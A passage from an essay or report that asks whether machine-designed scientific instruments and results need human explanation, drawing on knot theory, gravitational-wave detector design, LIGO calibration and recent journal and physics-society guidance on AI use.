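One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its accuracy depended mainly on three of the measurements. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They then constructed knots that broke the rule, corrected it, and proved that

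|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* × vol × inj⁻³.

Here σ is the signature, *c* is a constant, and vol and inj are two other geometric properties of the knot. The proof does not depend on the network, so it would be just as valid if the network had been right by accident.

In Duede's other example, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that did not, it would rank the first higher about 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the existing theory. Researchers then found three measures of stress in the ground that accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, and used these measures to improve the theory.

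People ended up with a theorem in one case and a better theory in the other, and neither was the network's output. With a machine-made design, people build the output itself. Duede's argument can still apply, but only if they justify the design, as he puts it, "by means distinct from those used to produce it".

This condition fits the cases fairly well. PyTheus suggested a way to entangle photons, and a separate analysis and a laboratory experiment justified it. A simulator selected the evolved antenna, and a measurement confirmed it. The main evidence for a Urania design comes from the same simulator that guided the search, and when the researchers separately calculated thermal noise, they found a serious fault. The A-Lab used a neural network to help decide whether its robots had succeeded. This put an opaque program in the context of justification, and critics found many of the errors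 there.

Duede's condition leaves open how distinct the other means have to be. A second simulator with the same assumptions would barely satisfy it.

A machine-written proof is the clearest example of a result that people can be sure of without understanding it. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and nobody can explain why the theorem is true. The remaining risks are mainly a bug in the checker or a formal statement that does not match the intended theorem. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* notes that AI agents can explore aggressively in this setting because the checker catches their failures, and that physics analyses have no comparable check. A simulator is only a model of the instrument, so even a formal proof that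 one of Urania's designs reaches a certain sensitivity would apply only to the simulator's equations. It would rule out a mistake in solving them, but it could not show that they include every source of noise in a real detector.

### What counts as understanding

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and chemical reaction. They argue that it would transform science but would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to grasp how the predictions come about. To define what is missing, they use a theory by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, which has two criteria:

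- People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it.
- A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

An explanation meets the second criterion if it lets an expert predict how a design will behave after a change. Krenn and colleagues chose this theory because one can test it by observing what scientists can do with an idea. In their example, a machine-discovered battery material fails the test, even if it is the best ever found, because chemists cannot use its principles elsewhere without computation.

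The criterion makes understanding depend on the people involved. A design may be intelligible to a specialist in gravitational wave detectors but baffling to a chip designer. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought understanding was subjective and therefore irrelevant to the philosophy of science. For a device, this subjectivity is less of a problem than it sounds, because one can ask whether the people who will operate and repair it understand it well enough.

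Several explanations that people found for machine-made designs pass the test, including path identity and the account of how light pressure amplifies the signal in one of Urania's detectors. The symmetry argument about the evolved antenna passes it for only one of the antenna's properties.

Krenn and colleagues also describe three roles that a computer can play in scientific understanding.

A computer acts as a *computational microscope* when it shows people something that experiments cannot yet show. For example, a simulation of the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 revealed new functions of the sugar molecules on its spike protein.

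As a *resource of inspiration*, or muse, a machine produces something surprising that people then turn into a general idea. A computer search for crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, where researchers had expected densely packed NH₃ molecules. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, familiar from acid-base chemistry, and could then apply the idea to other materials under pressure without a simulation. Melvin's puzzling setup is another example.

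As an *agent of understanding*, the computer itself would generalise and apply a concept to new phenomena. Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in 2022. Zhou and Sengupta's more recent experiment with metal patterns tested one of the required abilities, because the language model had to predict the effects of its edits without a simulation. It did not test whether the model could transfer what it had learned to a different kind of device.

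A design can be useful without filling any of these roles. The antenna on Space Technology 5 met its specification, but nobody seems to have drawn a new principle from its shape. So far, most of Urania's designs have neither been useful nor taught anyone much, although that could change if people study them.

### Scaling up and repairing a design

People can often test a device in new conditions instead of explaining it. Engineers who want to know how an antenna performs at another angle can turn it and measure. An explanation matters more when the test is impossible or would come too late.

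Accepting a design without an explanation is risky. Some of the programs that a language model wrote for families of quantum states were right for the three smallest sizes but wrong for larger ones. Researchers caught these failures because they could still compute the larger sizes.

Building a large detector would raise this problem. Suppose physicists test one of Urania's layouts in Caltech's 40-metre laboratory and then want to build it with 4-kilometre arms, which are 100 times longer. The effects that limit the detector would not all change by the same factor. For cavities of comparable stability, the spot of light on a mirror would be about 10 times wider. The standard quantum limit on noise power would fall by a factor of 10,000 if the mirrors kept the same mass. To predict how the large version will behave, physicists need to know which effects determine the performance of the small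 one. A simulator can calculate the combined result, but only for the effects it includes.

Repair is difficult for a similar reason. Suppose an instrument has 50 settings and each takes an hour to test. Testing them all takes about two days. If the fault only appears when two particular settings are wrong together, there are 1,225 pairs to test, which takes about 51 days. Someone who understands the instrument can use the symptoms to rule out most of the pairs.

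An optimiser can compensate for some faults even when nobody can explain the design, much as retuning made up for small errors in Urania's simplified designs. But it can change only the settings it has been allowed to adjust. It might compensate for a dirty mirror without revealing that the mirror is dirty, and the problem could then get worse. This hardly matters for a cheap part that engineers can replace, but at an observatory people have to find the cause.

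### A signal that nobody has seen before

The case for requiring an explanation is perhaps strongest when an instrument reports something new. Engineers know what signal they fed into an antenna, but no one knows in advance what signal an unfamiliar source of gravitational waves should produce. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* makes the general point that researchers cannot fully validate a method on situations they have not yet observed, which is where new discoveries lie. Researchers may not be able to rely on repeated observations either, because a discovery can rest on a single event, as the first gravitational wave detection did.

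LIGO's physicists deal with part of this problem by creating artificial signals of known size. They shine an extra laser on a mirror at the end of an arm. Light of power *P* that reflects straight back pushes the mirror with a force of 2*P*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. If the power varies by *P* at a frequency of ω/2π, a freely moving mirror of mass *m* moves back and forth by

*x* = 2*P* / (*cm*ω²).

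Each mirror weighs about 40 kilograms, so varying the laser's power by 10 milliwatts at 100 hertz moves it by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly the change in arm length that the first detected wave caused. The physicists compare this known movement with the detector's output. To do this, they have to understand the laser and the mirror, but not every detail of the detector.

An artificial signal can also test the people who analyse the data. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added one. The others found it, studied it for months and prepared a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was artificial. At the time of the test, nobody had detected a gravitational wave.

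This kind of calibration also applies to signals that nobody has injected. If a detector responds in proportion to its input and does not change over time, its response to any waveform follows from its response to sine waves, because every waveform is a sum of them. Physicists can therefore predict how it will respond to a wave whose shape nobody anticipated.

Pushing on one mirror does not have the same effect as a gravitational wave, which acts on the whole instrument at once. In LIGO, the wave's effect on the long arms dominates, so it is fairly easy to convert the response to a push into the response to a wave. Urania's all-purpose design also has a 3-kilometre filter cavity that sends light back into the interferometer, so the conversion would need a trustworthy model of the whole layout.

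Calibration also does not show what caused a particular output. The cause could be a gravitational wave, a tremor in the ground or a fault in a laser. LIGO has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, and a real wave reaches both within about 10 milliseconds. Requiring a matching signal in both detectors within that time rules out most local disturbances, whether or not anyone can explain the design.

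Scientists therefore need to know how a gravitational wave produces the detector's output and what else could produce it, but they don't need a full explanation of the design. They could trust a detection without knowing why the layout is quieter than Voyager, as long as they had measured the new detector's noise and response.

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* makes a related distinction between suboptimal tools and biased ones. A program that recognises 60% of the particle collisions of interest, instead of 80%, needs more data but leads to no false discovery if physicists account for its efficiency correctly. Similarly, a detector half as sensitive as its designers had computed would be an expensive disappointment, but one whose response differed from its calibration would be worse, because people would draw wrong conclusions from its data.

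### What people require in practice

Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different* that standards of evidence vary across physics. They also depend on whether people want to publish a design, fly it or build an observatory around it.

| Requirement | Who can insist on it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Journals | Binding for publication there |
| Released code and designs | Journals and funders | Depends on their rules, with uneven enforcement |
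| Disclosure of AI use | Journals | Binding where a journal requires it |
| Qualification tests | Whoever buys or flies the hardware | Binding for that project |
| Prototype before a large facility | Funders and project reviewers | Mostly custom |
| Calibration with artificial signals | The team that runs the instrument | Custom, but hard to do without |
| Independent replication | Usually nobody | Custom |

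Peer reviewers judge the evidence in a paper and normally do not repeat the work. Large collaborations add their own checks before submission. Caterina Doglioni, a particle physicist in the ATLAS collaboration at CERN, told Malone that her field has "very large review committees that check basically everything that goes on". Outsiders can check more than reviewers do when code and data are released, as the A-Lab's critics did with its published X-ray patterns. But a promise to release code can be hard to enforce, as the dispute over Google's chip program showed.

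Qualification tests are stricter. An antenna that does not meet a mission's numerical requirements does not fly, however well its designers can explain it. Engineers typically also shake flight hardware to imitate a launch and expose it to heat and cold in a vacuum. None of these tests depends on who or what designed the part.

Physicists test new techniques for large detectors on smaller instruments even when they understand the techniques well. They had worked out the theory of squeezed light in interferometers by the early 1980s, but the technique still took decades to develop. GEO600, a detector in Germany with 600-metre arms, began to use it routinely around 2010, and LIGO began to use it in regular observing runs in 2019. An unexplained layout is unlikely to need less development, although no law or general rule specifies how much testing it needs.

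Replication is the least binding of these requirements. Journals publish results before anyone has repeated them, and a second laboratory would have to find its own money and spend weeks or months on a device that someone else has already reported. This helps to explain why so few machine-made designs have been tested independently.

The newest binding rules concern disclosure. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) announces that two medical journals now require an explicit statement on AI use in every published paper. The statement must say which tools the authors used and for what tasks, and the editors list experimental design as one such task. The journals don't penalize AI use, but they hold authors responsible for the accuracy of its output. Academic Jobs' *APS Updates AI Policy for Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) reports that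 in June 2026 the American Physical Society (APS) began allowing more uses of AI in its journals while strengthening its requirements for disclosure and human accountability. The American Astronomical Society has also issued guidelines for its journals, which it says cover preparing and reviewing manuscripts.

According to Malone, the preprint server arXiv has introduced one-year bans for authors whose papers contain obvious signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. This rule would not apply to a machine-made design with a carefully written description, even if the design were wrong.

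### Guidelines for AI in physics

The most detailed guidance comes from VERaiPHY, an initiative that publishes reviews on how to check machine learning in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. One of these reviews, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (July 2026), uses "interpretability" for understanding how a model makes decisions well enough to anticipate its behaviour, and "explainability" for being able to say in physical terms why it gave a particular output. Another, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), is about these two concepts.

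According to the July review, interpretability is essential when a system controls an experiment or decides which data to keep. At a particle collider, for instance, a program has to select collisions within microseconds. Physicists do not need to understand each decision, but they have to know the overall strategy well enough to see what it might miss. Explainability is essential when an output could lead to a claim about nature. If a program flags an unusual group of events, physicists need to know what is unusual about them before they can tell a new effect from a fault in the detector.

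The review treats both as optional when people have already validated a tool thoroughly, when it only speeds up a calculation whose results they can verify, or when they use it to explore ideas. A design program seems to belong mainly in the last group. Its search can stay opaque if people test the resulting design separately, as Duede's argument also implies. The review adds that people should test exploratory ideas on data that did not help produce them. For a design, the equivalent would be a new measurement or a sufficiently different simulator.

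These categories do not quite cover a machine-designed instrument that people build and use to collect data. The review covers detector design under data collection and warns that information a detector fails to record is lost permanently. But its advice on interpretability concerns learned models that make decisions or process data, whereas a machine-designed interferometer consists of mirrors and lasers. Its reasoning about unusual events still applies, because physicists must be able to tell a real signal from a fault in both cases.

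This guidance is voluntary. *VERaiPHY* (2026), an overview of the series, describes it as an evolving project in a field where methods, terminology and best practices are changing quickly.

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (October 2026) proposes ten requirements for AI agents that work with experimental physicists: honesty, verification, traceable steps, communication, focus, safe autonomy, adaptability, use of resources, physics-informed reasoning and experimental reasoning.

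Some of these recommendations would help with the problems in earlier cases. Users should fix the measure of success in advance so that an agent cannot exploit it. Numbers should come from code that can be rerun, and every figure should have a recorded source. Separate agents, preferably based on a different language model, should check results without seeing the reasoning behind them. AI-Mandel would not have met the preference for a different model, because its agents all used the same one.

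The closest thing to a requirement for explanation is that agents should check whether results are physically plausible, including their units, scales and symmetries. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but unfamiliar designs can look implausible and still be right. Krenn's doubts about the odd results from Melvin and PyTheus led to closer analysis, which is a better response than rejecting them at once.

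The same paper's introduction goes further than the ten requirements. It says researchers need to work out physical principles from an AI's output, find the range over which those principles hold, and connect them with independent evidence, so that a human author can publicly endorse the finding. This comes close to making an explanation part of a scientific result. The requirements are one group's proposal, and the group leaves precise measurement of its framework's performance to future work.

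The American Physical Society (APS) is also preparing a statement on AI, separate from its journals' rules. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale University's physics department, was still leading that effort in early September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an age of AI a physicist seeks what endures* (2026). APS does not appear to have adopted a statement since. Its council must vote on such statements, which APS says happens at one of two meetings a year. According to APS's *Policy Statements*, they express the society's lasting positions and guide its own activities. An adopted statement could influence journals and funders, but would not by itself oblige a laboratory to explain a design.

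None of these rules and guidelines is specific to machine-made designs, and none makes an explanation a general condition for accepting one. The disclosure rules come closest because they can cover the use of AI in designing an experiment. But they require researchers to report which tool they used, not whether anyone understands the result or has tested it by other means. It is also unclear which search programs count as AI. Krenn's group has not always used that term for Urania, and Thompson's evolutionary algorithm had little in common with the tools that today's policies are mostly meant to cover. Two equally puzzling designs could therefore face different disclosure requirements because one came from a language model and the other from an older kind of search.
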